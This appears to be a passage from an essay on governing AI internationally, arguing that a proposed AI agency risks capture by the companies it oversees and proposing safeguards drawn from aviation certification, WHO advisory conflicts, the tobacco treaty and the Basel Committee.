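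Grant and Keohane note that companies answer to courts and regulators at home, but globally they answer mainly to customers and public opinion. Shareholders are unlikely to object to conduct that profits the company at outsiders' expense. An AI agency could provide the missing global oversight, but only if the companies did not end up directing it.

The risk is greater for AI than it was for nuclear power, because private companies have most of the leading researchers and the best models. According to the IPS Journal, when the Security Council discussed the dangers of AI in September 2026, the only invited speaker from outside the industry was Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. Apart from the representatives of member countries, no speakers were women or came from civil society or the Global South.

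The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of a regulator depending on a company's knowledge. Boeing employees authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration did much of the work. They understood the aircraft better than the government's engineers did, but they worked for the company that wanted to sell it.

International bodies have had similar trouble with advisers. In 2010 journalists at the BMJ, a medical journal, reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on stockpiling flu drugs had taken fees from the drugs' makers. The WHO had also withheld the names of the committee members who advised it during the 2009 flu pandemic, to protect them from outside pressure. A review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing, but the secrecy had made it harder for the WHO to answer suspicions.

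Governments that joined the WHO's tobacco treaty must protect their health policies from the industry's interests, and they have done so by keeping tobacco companies at a distance. An AI agency could not keep AI companies at a distance, because it would need their engineers to explain how their systems work. It could let the companies give evidence but not draft its standards or vote on them. It could also publish its advisers' financial interests and bar inspectors, for a few years, from joining any company they had inspected. It would need its own computing power to test models without the developer's help, and salaries high enough to compete with the companies for staff.

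Member governments would need experts too. The IPS Journal article points out that the Basel Committee, which coordinates banking rules, works because its members send officials with similar jobs. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those that exist cannot investigate or punish companies. A delegate without technical staff might rely on a company's briefing before voting on that company's conduct. The agency could pay for independent advisers whom smaller delegations choose themselves, which would cost little compared with its inspections.
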